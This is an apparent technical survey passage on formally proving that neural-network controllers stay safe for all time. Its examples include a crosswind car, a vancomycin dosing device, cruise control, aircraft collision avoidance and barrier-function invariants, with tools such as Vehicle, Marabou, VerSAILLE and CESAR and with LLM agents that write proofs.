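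The model gives the car's position only at whole time steps, a simplification that Daggitt acknowledges. If the car moves in a straight line between steps, it stays on the road throughout, since both ends of the line are on the road. A curved path would need a further argument.

### How Vehicle connects the two proofs

The car's ψ uses road units, but networks usually work with rescaled numbers. The car's network takes inputs between 0 and 1, so the software converts each reading x to z = (x + 4)/8. A query for the network verifier must use z, while the proof about the road uses x. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) call the lack of a practical way to join such proofs the "embedding gap" in *Vehicle*. People commonly write the requirement separately for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant, then judge informally that the versions agree.

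Their tool, Vehicle, is a language in which the user writes ψ once, in road units, together with the conversion. The compiler then produces the other versions. For the verifier Marabou, it replaces x with 8z − 4, which turns the controller's condition into

−1.25 < y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ − 4 < 1.25,

where y is the network's output. The input range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625. Negating the condition gives two queries over this range, one for each way to break it:

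- Is there an input with y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≥ 5.25?
- Is there an input with y + 16z₀ − 8z₁ ≤ 2.75?

If Marabou proves that neither input exists, ψ(N) holds. If it finds one, Vehicle converts that input back into sensor readings. Vehicle can verify only conditions that Marabou supports, so it rejects a condition that has nonlinear constraints or mixes "for all" with "there exists", and reports which part caused the problem. For training, Vehicle turns the same ψ into a loss function that measures how badly a network violates it. Training on this loss makes ψ more likely to hold but does not guarantee it, so the verifier still has to check the trained network.

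After verification, Vehicle exports ψ to a proof assistant. The 2024 version supported only Agda, and Daggitt adds Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The car's safety theorem now has a proof in all four. None of the exported files contains the network's weights:

| Proof assistant | How the network appears | How ψ appears | Does the proof assistant use Vehicle's record of the verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
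| Agda | Function with a type but no definition | Statement accepted after a call to Vehicle | Yes |
| Rocq | Function with a type but no definition | Axiom | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | Parameter of a locale | Assumption of the locale | No |
| Imandra | Opaque function | Axiom | No |

An Isabelle locale is a named context with its own assumptions. Every theorem proved inside it includes those assumptions as hypotheses, so they do not have to be added as global axioms.

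The record in the last column contains the verifier's results and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file. Agda may recheck a proof several times a minute while someone edits it, which is too often to run Marabou each time, so Vehicle compares hashes instead. If someone retrains the network after verification, the hash no longer matches and the proof fails.

In all four systems, the kernel checks that ψ is sufficient for safety, but not that the network satisfies ψ. The evidence that it does depends on Marabou's answer and on two translations by Vehicle, one into queries and the other an export into the language of the proof assistant. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the translation into queries is correct, but did not do so for the export. The 2026 paper gives a written proof for the main step of the export, assuming that Vehicle's type-checker works correctly. The export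 to Agda also assumes that real numbers can be replaced with fractions, which Daggitt considers sound unless the network uses functions such as tanh, whose values are generally not fractions.

Checking the network inside the proof assistant would remove most of the need for this trust, but when Daggitt and colleagues surveyed the field, the largest networks verified entirely that way had only a few hundred neurons. Proof certificates are more practical. The verifier would output a proof along with its answer, and the proof assistant would check it. Imandra already has a verified checker for Marabou's proofs, although Vehicle does not yet use it.

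Even without certificates, Vehicle closes a gap in VerSAILLE, the earlier method with which Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer derive ψ from an already proved set of permitted actions. VerSAILLE relies on a pen-and-paper argument to join the verifier's result to the proof about the system. With Vehicle, both proofs start from the same text. Adding a proof assistant to Vehicle also takes fairly little code. Each export is fewer than 1,000 lines, compared with about 64,000 for Vehicle's connections to training software and verifiers.

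### A controller for antibiotic doses

The car moves in discrete steps, but many physical systems change continuously. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the scheme to a simulated device that gives a patient regular doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too low a concentration in the blood may leave the infection untreated, and too high a one can damage the kidneys. The controller reads this concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, then chooses the next dose. It is a ReLU network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

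The physical model is the one-compartment equation, which treats the body as a single well-mixed volume V. At time t after a dose D, the concentration from that dose is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it clears it. The two rates must differ, or the formula divides by zero. The concentration rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

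t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ).

Let f(c) be the dose that the controller chooses at concentration c. The condition is

for all c between 0 and C_safe: c + C(f(c), t*) ≤ C_safe.

The condition requires that the current concentration plus the peak added by the new dose stay under the limit, even if none of the drug already present clears before that peak. For a given patient, the exponentials at t* are constants, so the condition is linear in the concentration and the dose, as Marabou requires.

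The proof that ψ is sufficient runs by induction over the doses. The device gives doses D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on at intervals of length T, and T must be at least t*. The total concentration is the sum

C_Σ(t) = max(0, C(D₀, t)) + max(0, C(D₁, t − T)) + max(0, C(D₂, t − 2T)) + …

The maximum removes doses that the device has not yet given, for which the formula produces a negative number.

In the base case there is one dose, D₀ = f(c₀), where c₀ is the concentration at the start. Its contribution is at most C(D₀, t*), and since c₀ is not negative,

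C(D₀, t*) ≤ c₀ + C(D₀, t*) ≤ C_safe.

For the induction step, suppose the total from the first n doses stays within the limit. The next dose comes at time nT, so the limit holds until then. At time nT, every earlier dose is at least T old, so it has passed its peak and its contribution is falling. The earlier doses together therefore contribute at most c′, their total at time nT, from then on. The controller reads c′ and gives a dose of f(c′), which adds at most C(f(c′), t*). By ψ, the sum is within the limit.

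This step also requires that doses are never negative. If the next dose were negative, the formula would produce a positive number before time nT. The maximum would not remove that number, so the dose would change the total before the device gives it. Vehicle therefore verifies this requirement as a second property of the network.

### Bounding the irrational terms

The exponentials at t* are usually irrational, and Vehicle cannot express them. The user supplies fractions just above and below each one, and Rocq proves that these bounds are correct. The specification then has to choose the bounds that overestimate the peak. Which ones do so depends on the signs in the formula:

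- If kₐ > kₑ, the fraction in front is positive. So is the difference e^(−kₑt*) − e^(−kₐt*), because the slower rate leaves the larger exponential. Overestimating the peak requires the upper bound for the first exponential and the lower bound for the second.
- If kₐ < kₑ, both factors are negative and their product is again positive. Overestimating it means making the difference more negative, with the lower bound for the first exponential and the upper bound for the second.

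Sirman and colleagues reverse the signs in both cases in their prose, and therefore also reverse the choice of bounds. Both are correct in their Vehicle specification.

The constants in the exported Rocq file show what the mistake would do. They are kₐ = 4.5, kₑ = 3.5, V = 10 and C_safe = 30. The first exponential is about 0.41495, with bounds of 0.4149 and 0.4150, and the second is about 0.32274, with bounds of 0.3227 and 0.3228. The peak per unit of dose is then

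- true value: 0.041495
- specification: 0.45 × (0.4150 − 0.3227) = 0.041535
- rule in the prose: 0.45 × (0.4149 − 0.3228) = 0.041445.

The specification is slightly conservative. The rule in the prose would allow a dose of 723.8 units for a patient with no drug in the blood, and the concentration would then peak at about 30.03. This is only slightly over the limit, but it would make the reduction unsound.

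A little algebra avoids the two cases altogether. At the peak, kₐe^(−kₐt*) = kₑe^(−kₑt*), and substituting this into the formula gives

C(D, t*) = (D/V)·e^(−kₑt*).

This needs one upper bound, whichever rate is larger.

Marabou does not accept strict inequalities in its queries, so Sirman and colleagues verify a stricter property, with "less than" in place of "at most", whose negation is not a strict inequality. But at the limit, c = C_safe, no dose satisfies the stricter property, not even zero. They therefore require it only up to 99% of the limit. Above that, the dose must be below 0.001, which they treat as zero. A real pump would also have to treat such doses as zero, since the network always outputs a small positive number.

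### What the dosing theorem covers

The starting concentration c₀ enters the theorem only as the controller's input for choosing the first dose. The total C_Σ adds up the doses and has no term for drug already in the blood. The theorem therefore covers only the drug that the device has given, which accounts for the whole concentration only if the patient starts with none.

In the one-compartment model, clearance is proportional to concentration, so the contributions of separate doses add up exactly. Both papers describe C_Σ as an over-approximation because the body clears the drug faster at higher concentrations, but the model already includes this effect. There is therefore no slack that might make up for some of the missing drug.

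Adding the term c₀·e^(−kₑt) to the total would repair the theorem, provided that no earlier dose is still waiting to be absorbed. The induction would still work because the new term only decreases and ψ already accounts for c₀ when the controller chooses the first dose. The controller in the model would then have to read the corrected total, as a real blood test would, instead of C_Σ, which is too low for these patients. With the exported constants, the difference is small because doses are 2 time units apart and less than 0.1% of the original drug remains by the second dose. However, the theorem allows intervals as short as t*, after which about 41% remains.

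Rocq could not have detected the omission, because the proof is correct for the total as defined. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) warns more generally that Lean, another proof assistant, checks theorems but guarantees nothing about definitions, and that a small change to a definition can make a wrong statement provable.

The theorem also treats f as one fixed function, with the patient's temperature and white blood cell count held constant, although both change during treatment. The guarantee still holds if they stay within the verified ranges, such as 36.5 to 40 °C, because ψ holds for every value there and each induction step uses ψ only once. The patient's rates, kₐ and kₑ, are a more serious limitation. The Rocq proof covers any positive kₐ and kₑ that differ, but Marabou checks the network for one pair at a time, so a new patient needs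 a new run. The guarantee also assumes that the rates stay constant, but kₑ depends on kidney function, and vancomycin can damage the kidneys.

The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long, with roughly 860 proof commands, and uses about 200 results and definitions from existing libraries. Daggitt believes it is the first proof in a general-purpose proof assistant that a continuous system with a neural controller stays safe for all time. The proof does not cover whether the patient recovers. A controller that gave only negligible doses would satisfy every condition, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well theirs treats an infection.

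### AI agents that write the system proof

Sirman and colleagues list the time needed to find ψ and prove it sufficient as one drawback of their method. The claim that ψ is sufficient does not involve the network, so it is an ordinary theorem about a physical system. In 2026, AI agents began to write proofs of such theorems.

*LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) connects OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The model analyses the theorem and proposes a proof script, which KeYmaera X runs, reporting where it fails. The model then summarises the lessons from the failed attempt and tries again. The five test problems included a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear plant, which had taken a human expert three days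 to prove. KeYmaera X's own automation solved none of the five. The model solved all of them, each within eight runs and $24 of model calls. When it received the full history of its attempts instead of a summary, it solved only two.

One of the five is about a forest department that must keep predators and prey above minimum numbers for all time. It can add animals only at unpredictable intervals. The agent's 49-line proof relies on the population equations having an equilibrium above both minimums. If the department tops up both populations to exactly that point, they stay there however long the next interval lasts. An induction over the rounds then extends the argument to all time, as in the crosswind proof.

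These theorems state that some safe choice always exists, but the scheme needs a condition that guarantees the safety of every controller satisfying it. Kabra and colleagues come closer to this in a second experiment, where the model also had to work out which choices are safe. It succeeded on four of the five problems, each time producing a control envelope, which can serve as ψ.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses agents both to search for invariants and to prove them. It verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems. For those 81, automatic solvers proved 253 of the 296 required statements, and an agent proved the other 43 in Lean. The controllers are formulas that the model proposes, not neural networks. The agent can write only the proof, not the theorem, and an automatic check rejects proofs with gaps or with axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. A Lean version of Vehicle's Rocq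 export would fail that check because it would include ψ(N) as an axiom. Stating ψ as an assumption of the theorem, as the Isabelle export does, would avoid the problem.

Agents have also written parts of larger Lean proofs in neighbouring fields. For *Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote the formal steps of a proof about how chemical reaction systems converge. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), a coding agent running Claude Opus 5.5 added the final correctness theorems for a program that learns simple automata.

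Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026) explain in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* that an agent that writes such a proof does not have to be trustworthy, because the kernel checks every step. People still have to make sure that the formal statement expresses what they meant. For the dosing device, that includes comparing the definition of the total with what a blood test would measure.

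## Using a proven set of permitted actions as the controller's specification

For the crosswind car and the dosing device, someone had to devise a condition on the network and prove it sufficient. For many other machines, control engineers have already published rules for which actions are safe in each state, along with proofs. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, turns such a rule, called a control envelope, into a specification for a network. The envelope usually permits several actions in each state, which leaves room to train the network for comfort or fuel economy. If the network never outputs an action outside the envelope, the envelope's safety proof applies to the network too.

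### The cruise-control envelope

Teuber and colleagues write envelopes in differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control physical systems. The programs have seven building blocks:

| Program | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the value of e |
| x := * | Sets x to any number |
| ?Q | Continues if Q is true and otherwise discards the run |
| x′ = f(x) & Q | Lets x follow the differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
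| α; β | Runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α* | Repeats α any number of times, including zero |

Several of these leave a choice open, so a program can have many runs from the same state. The formula [α]ψ is true in a state if ψ holds at the end of every run of α that starts there.

In the cruise-control model, the lead car drives at a constant speed. Let d be the gap between the cars, v the speed at which the gap is closing (negative if it is growing) and a the following car's acceleration. The car can brake at up to B and accelerate at up to A, and its controller acts at least once every T seconds. The envelope permits full braking at any time. It permits coasting, or any other acceleration in the car's range, if a test passes:

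ctrl = (a := −B) ∪ (a := 0; ?coast) ∪ (a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A and choose)).

The plant uses a clock c to limit the motion between two decisions to T seconds:

plant = c := 0; (d′ = −v, v′ = a, c′ = 1 & c ≤ T).

(The paper's main text and its appendix give the acceleration opposite signs. In these formulas, braking is negative.) The claim to prove is

start → [(ctrl; plant)*] d > 0,

where "start" describes the allowed starting states. The loop can stop after any number of rounds, and the motion within a round can stop at any moment up to T. Every moment of every drive is therefore the end of some run, so the formula covers all time, including the moments between decisions.

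The two tests come from the stopping distance. Under full braking, the gap shrinks by v²/(2B) before it stops closing. Call the rest of the gap the margin:

m = d − v²/(2B).

The invariant is m > 0. The published version also allows m = 0, but a car that starts there and brakes fully ends with a gap of exactly zero, which the safety property excludes. Differentiating the margin gives

m′ = −v − v·a/B = −v·(1 + a/B).

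For a = −B this is zero. Full braking keeps the margin constant, which is why it needs no test. For any other permitted acceleration, the margin shrinks while the gap is closing and grows while the gap is opening. It is usually enough, then, to check the margin at the end of the longest possible interval:

coast: d − Tv > v²/(2B)
choose: d − Tv − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B).

The exception is when the car brakes hard enough to turn a closing gap into an opening one within the interval. The margin is then smallest at the turning point, so "choose" also requires d > v²/(2|a|) to ensure that some gap remains there.

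Teuber and colleagues set A = B = 100 and T = 0.1. In metres and seconds, such braking would be about ten times gravity, so these values are for testing the method, not for describing a real car. At v = 80, the stopping distance is 32. With a gap of 45, coasting for 0.1 seconds leaves 37, which is more than the stopping distance, so the envelope permits coasting and also accelerations up to almost 57. With a gap of 39, coasting would leave only 31, so the car has to brake at about 12 or more. With a gap of 32 or less, even full braking cannot stop the car in time.

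### From the envelope to a query about the network

Once KeYmaera X has checked the envelope's proof, VerSAILLE needs two formulas. One describes the permitted actions, and an existing technique called ModelPlex extracts it from the envelope automatically. The result, ζc, is plain arithmetic without loops or differential equations. It relates the values before a decision to the values after it, which carry a plus sign. For cruise control, ζc is

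a⁺ = −B, or
a⁺ = 0 and coast, or
−B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A and choose (with a⁺ in place of a).

If ζc holds for a change, ModelPlex guarantees that the envelope has a run that makes exactly that change. The formula ζs is the inductive invariant from the envelope's proof, which here is d > v²/(2B).

VerSAILLE then uses a network verifier to check whether any input satisfies ζs while the network's output violates ζc. If a network brakes at only 5 when v = 80 and d = 39, that state would be a counterexample, because it satisfies the invariant but the envelope requires braking of about 12. The query contains squares and nested alternatives, so it goes to Mosaic.

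The soundness theorem covers any network g, any envelope with a proof of

start → [(ctrl; plant)*] ψ,

and any ζc and ζs obtained as above. If a sound verifier finds no input of g that satisfies ζs and violates ζc, then

start → [(α_g; plant)*] ψ

is also true in every state. Here α_g is a hybrid program that behaves exactly like g. It sets the outputs to arbitrary numbers and then discards every run in which they differ from what the network computes. The theorem also applies to networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, although the team's verifier handles only ReLU networks.

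The proof proceeds round by round. If the system is in a state that satisfies ζs, the verifier has shown that the network's action there satisfies ζc, so the envelope permits that action. The plant then moves as it would under the envelope. Since ζs is an inductive invariant of the envelope's system, the next state also satisfies ζs, and the argument repeats. Every run of the network's system is therefore a run of the envelope's system, and all of those are safe. In logical terms, the network refines the envelope. The network may do anything in states outside ζs, because the loop never reaches them.

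In terms of the general scheme for joining a network proof to a system proof, the condition on the network is "ζs implies ζc".

Networks usually work properly only in the range they were trained on, so VerSAILLE allows limits on the variables. It adds a test to the plant to discard every run that leaves the range. For cruise control, the range is a gap of up to 100 and a relative speed of up to 200 in either direction. The guarantee has no time limit, but it no longer holds if the lead car gets more than 100 ahead. A real car would need a separate safety argument for larger gaps.

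### Results for cruise control

The cruise controller in which Mosaic found violations chose an action outside the envelope on about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes in simulation. Teuber and colleagues retrained it, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the regions that the verifier had found. After two rounds of retraining, the verifier proved the network safe except at gaps below 0.08 with a relative speed close to zero. An emergency brake can take over in that small region.

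The team also tried four closed-loop tools from the 2022 ARCH competition on 0.009% of the same state space. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and the other three gave no answer. VerSAILLE's 124-second check of the retrained network covered the rest of the range for all time. The comparison favours VerSAILLE in one respect, because its time excludes the human work on the envelope, which closed-loop tools do not need. Current closed-loop tools settle the competition's own cruise-control benchmark in seconds.

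### Results for aircraft collision avoidance

The largest test concerns networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending. They imitate part of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The aim is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A separate network, with 270 ReLUs, is used for each previous advisory. Each network chooses among nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min".

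Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe in differential dynamic logic, along with an invariant. The model in that proof assumes that the pilot follows each advisory with a minimum vertical acceleration of either a quarter or a third of gravity.

The analysis covered intruders in level flight, with a height difference of up to 8,000 feet, a vertical speed of the pilot's own aircraft of up to 100 feet per second, and between 6 and 40 seconds until the possible near collision. It found two of the eight networks safe:

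| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
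| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

The region counts do not rank the networks by danger, because a region can be large or tiny.

In one of the failures, the network's advice to the pilot changes from climbing at 1,500 ft/min or more to descending at 1,500 ft/min or more, and a near collision follows six seconds later. A rough calculation shows why a late reversal is dangerous. An aircraft climbing at 1,500 ft/min rises 25 feet every second. If it accelerates downward at a third of gravity, it takes about 4.7 seconds to reach an equally fast descent, and by then it is back at the height where it began the reversal. After six seconds it is only about 35 feet below that height, whereas continuing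 to climb would have taken it 150 feet above.

The word "safe" in the table has a narrow meaning. Following earlier work, the analysis ignored "clear of conflict" advisories, so it did not check whether a network fails to issue a needed warning. A network that always output "clear of conflict" would pass. The two proofs also depend on the intruder flying level. In a less thorough search with climbing and descending intruders, the team found near collisions for these two networks as well. In one case, the network for "do not climb" issued an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more.

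### What a violation of the envelope means

VerSAILLE's reduction is sound but not complete. If the network leaves the envelope, the safety proof no longer covers it, but the system will not necessarily crash. For example, an envelope that permits only full braking is easy to prove safe, but every useful cruise controller violates it.

The reaction time T can cause a milder form of the problem. With v = 80 and a gap of 39, the envelope forbids coasting because the next decision might come 0.1 seconds later. If the controller actually runs every 0.05 seconds, coasting once leaves a gap of 35. Full braking then uses 32 of that, and the cars end up 3 apart. An envelope built for T = 0.1 would reject this safe controller, and proving the envelope again with the smaller T fixes this. A violation can also lie in a state that the system never reaches, as with the crosswind car.

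Experiments on highway driving indicate how often violations lead to crashes. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied VerSAILLE to a car following another that can brake or accelerate at any time. The verifier returned 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Of the simulations started from sample inputs in these regions, 538 ended in a crash in ordinary traffic, and 3,593 did when the lead car made an emergency stop. At least three quarters of the regions therefore produced no crash even with an emergency stop, though those violations may still be dangerous under conditions that were not simulated. The 538 crashes in ordinary traffic were real faults of the network, since braking would have prevented every one.

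For the aircraft networks, too, Teuber and colleagues confirmed individual near collisions by following the trajectories. The number of regions alone does not show how many encounters would end in a near collision.

### Who supplies the envelope

Someone has to write the equations of motion, list the possible actions and find conditions under which each action is safe. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope for aircraft from the literature, proved the one for cruise control in KeYmaera X, and adapted a published proof for the Zeppelin. The network they trained for the Zeppelin flew 30,000 steps without a crash, because the faults the verifier later found showed up only under rare sequences of gusts.

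The conditions are the hardest part to get right, and a program can sometimes find them. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that fills in the conditions of an envelope after an engineer supplies the assumptions, actions, equations and safety property. In one example, a train moving at speed v must stop before the end of its permitted track, which is a distance d away. The train can accelerate at A or brake at B, and its controller acts at least once every T seconds.

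CESAR first looks for the invariant. Ideally, this is the set of all states from which some sequence of decisions keeps the train safe forever. Computing that set directly would mean analysing a loop of unlimited length, so CESAR restricts the train to a single strategy, braking forever. The loop then becomes one continuous braking manoeuvre, and solving its equations gives

d > v²/(2B).

Restricting the strategy can only make the set smaller, so the result is sound. CESAR then works out when each action keeps the train inside this set until the next decision. Braking always does. Accelerating does if

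d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B),

which is the cruise-control test "choose" with a = A. In this example CESAR can also prove that the simplification loses nothing, because no other action keeps the train safer than braking. The envelope then permits every action that can be safe in the worst case.

Some systems have no single action that is always a safe fallback. In one such example, a robot moves along a corridor with a corner and can go only left or down. It has to go left along the horizontal part and then turn down at the right moment. CESAR finds the envelope by allowing the fallback strategy to change action once. It also finds that this works only if the corridor is wider than the distance the robot travels between two decisions. The worst-case running time of the algebra behind CESAR grows doubly exponentially, which limits CESAR to fairly small models.

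*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent et al., 2025) extends the approach to environments that can act independently of the controller, such as another car that may brake or accelerate. The method also handles goals such as eventually reaching a destination, and it produces envelopes for which a computer can quickly check whether a given action is permitted. The GPT-5 agent that writes proofs for KeYmaera X has also found envelopes. In all these cases, the proof takes the equations and the list of actions as given, so any error in them carries over to the envelope undetected.

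### Using the envelope in training and while driving

The formula ζc can also guard a network that fails verification. A run-time monitor evaluates it for every action the network proposes and switches to a fallback, such as braking, whenever the formula is false. A shield is less drastic and takes the action the network rates highest among those that satisfy ζc.

Prebet and colleagues tested the monitor and the shield on their unsafe highway network, in 1,000 simulated drives that started inside the invariant. When the lead car made an emergency stop, the network alone crashed in 99.6% of the drives. With either one, it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. Both work with any network because safety no longer depends on the network's choices, but they require a fallback that is always available and a model that matches the real traffic.

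The team also trained a new network on more dangerous traffic, in which each surrounding car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in every control round. It had only 32 neurons and completed 1,000 test drives with an emergency-braking lead car without a crash. In 1.9 hours, the verifier nevertheless found 11,059 counterexample regions that the test drives had missed. Simulations started from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a braking lead car.

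In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch proposes using the envelope from the start of training. The monitor formula can return a number that measures how far an action is from the edge of the envelope, instead of only true or false. Adding this number to the reward gives the network feedback on a bad decision before a crash happens. A network trained this way should need the fallback less often, although it still has to pass verification. Mitsch also describes an open problem with the many training methods that use a critic, a learned component that predicts how well an action will turn out. If the critic rates an action as good but the envelope forbids it, either the critic is too optimistic or the envelope is too conservative, and there is no general way yet to tell which.

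### Envelopes that leave no room for error

An envelope can be safe in theory but useless for a real controller. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give the example of a robot that is at distance p from a wall and can only move towards it. The envelope permits any speed v ≥ 0 with p − Tv ≥ 0. This is safe if the motor produces exactly the speed that the controller chose. But once the robot reaches the wall, any unwanted forward movement causes a collision. Stopping earlier only postpones the problem, because the robot cannot back away and small errors can keep pushing it forward.

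The remedy is to change the envelope so that the robot can also reverse. If the error in the speed is at most δ, the new condition is

p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0,

and close to the wall the robot satisfies it by moving backwards. The network's specification changes in the same way. The verifier now has to show that the network's chosen speed is safe for every error between −δ and δ.

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert call an envelope robust if the controller always has a choice that stays safe whatever the error. They found that the cruise-control envelope with continuous acceleration is not robust to output errors, because as the margin approaches zero, the envelope permits only braking at almost exactly B. If the brakes deliver slightly less, B − ε, the margin shrinks at a rate of vε/B, and too little margin is left to absorb the loss. They modified the envelope and then proved a cruise controller safe for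 all time with bounded errors. The aircraft envelope was robust without modification, but only to a limited extent.

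## Invariants and barrier functions: safety for all time from a one-step check

A control envelope relies on an existing safety proof, which many systems lack. For these systems, a computer can search directly for an inductive invariant that contains no unsafe state. If it finds one, the system is safe for all time, even though the verifier has checked only one step.

### The three conditions

A barrier function B gives every state a number, and the states with B(x) ≤ 0 form the candidate set I. In discrete time, B must satisfy three conditions:

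- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x in X₀
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x in U
- B(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ 0 for every state x.

The first condition ensures that x(0) is in I. The third ensures that if x(k) is in I, so is x(k+1). Every later state is therefore in I, and the second condition ensures that no state in I is unsafe. The controller appears only in the third condition, which covers a single step.

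Every safe loop has an inductive invariant, because the set of all states it can reach is one. But that set may be too complicated to express with any formula or network of practical size. Some tools compute reachable sets until they stop growing, which also yields an invariant.

A system with one state variable shows how the check works:

x⁺ = 1.2x + π(x) + d, with |d| ≤ 0.1.

Here x⁺ is the next state and d an unknown disturbance. Left alone, the state grows by 20% at every step. Suppose that the loop starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and that states beyond 1 in either direction are unsafe. Take B(x) = |x| − 1, so that I is the interval [−1, 1]. A network verifier then proves an open-loop query:

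for all x in [−1, 1]: |π(x) + 0.7x| ≤ 0.2.

Rewriting the equation separates the part that the verifier has bounded:

x⁺ = 0.5x + (π(x) + 0.7x) + d
|x⁺| ≤ 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8.

The next state stays within 0.8, so [−1, 1] is invariant and the loop is safe for all time. Even a bound of 0.4 on the network would have been enough.

The starting interval [−0.5, 0.5] is another candidate for the same loop, and it can fail. At x = 0.5 the query allows the network to output −0.15, and with d = 0.1 the next state is 0.6 − 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.55, which is outside the interval. If the network does output this, [−0.5, 0.5] is not invariant, but the loop is still safe, so a failed candidate doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

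### A condition between the controller and the plant

The third condition involves the network and the plant together, and few tools handle both well. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, split it with an intermediate condition that they call a bridge. Writing a for the action, they look for a bridge that satisfies

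x ∈ I and a = π(x) ⇒ Bridge(x, a), and
Bridge(x, a) and x⁺ = f(x, a) ⇒ x⁺ ∈ I.

A network verifier checks the first statement, and an arithmetic solver checks the second, which contains no network. If both hold, no step leaves I. When I is invariant, a bridge always exists, because "x ∈ I and a = π(x)" is a valid bridge, although using it saves no work.

In the one-variable example, the bridge is |x| ≤ 1 together with |a + 0.7x| ≤ 0.2. It has to include the state as well as the action because the bound on the network allows actions between −0.9 and 0.9 over the whole interval. A solver given only this range would have to consider x = 1 with a = 0.9, which gives a next state of up to 2.2.

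Zhou and Tripakis build the bridge automatically by cutting I into boxes and computing a range of actions for each box. Suppose these ranges are as wide as the bound in the example allows. The interval [−1, 1] fails, and so do its two halves. After the next cut, [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5] pass because the next state stays within 0.9. The box [0.5, 1] fails because the next state could be 1.15, but its two halves pass, with next states of at most 0.85 and 0.975. The negative side is symmetric, so six boxes with their action ranges form the bridge. If the algorithm finds a box from which every action in the range leads outside I, it has disproved invariance and stops. It may also go on cutting forever, though this never happened in the tests.

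The tests used an object that moves around a plane, shifting at each step by a tenth of the network's two outputs. The candidate was a rectangle slightly smaller than the permitted region. For comparison, Zhou and Tripakis gave the undivided third condition to Z3, a general solver for logic and arithmetic:

| Neurons in each of two layers | Z3 alone | With a bridge | Is the rectangle invariant? |
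|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 s | 0.73 s | Yes |
| 48 | 410 s | 0.52 s | Yes |
| 56 | 1,204 s | 0.42 s | Yes |
| 64 | Over 1 hour | 0.76 s | Yes |
| 128 | Over 1 hour | 2.21 s | No |
| 512 | Over 1 hour | 3.04 s | Yes |
| 1,024 | Over 1 hour | 1.94 s | Yes |

In a second version, noise reduced each movement by an unknown factor of up to one half. The method proved the rectangle invariant for all nine networks trained on this version, in at most 5.2 seconds.

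The negative result for 128 neurons does not settle whether that loop is safe. Some states in the rectangle lead out of it in one step, but the object may never reach them, and the permitted region extends slightly beyond the rectangle on every side.

The running time depends mainly on the number of boxes, so wide networks add little to it here. More state variables would add much more, because each cut halves a box in every dimension, producing four pieces with two variables but 1,024 with ten. Zhou and Tripakis also chose the rectangle by hand, so their algorithm checks a proposed invariant but does not find one.

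### Barrier functions in continuous time

When the state changes continuously, there is no next state, so the third condition uses a rate of change instead. Let the plant follow dx/dt = F(x, π(x)). The chain rule gives the rate at which B changes along a run:

dB/dt = ∇B(x) · F(x, π(x)),

where the gradient ∇B(x) lists the slopes of B in each direction. The third condition becomes

B(x) = 0 ⇒ ∇B(x) · F(x, π(x)) < 0.

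A run could reach an unsafe state only if B rose from zero or below to a positive value. B would then pass through zero without falling, but the condition requires B to be falling wherever it equals zero.

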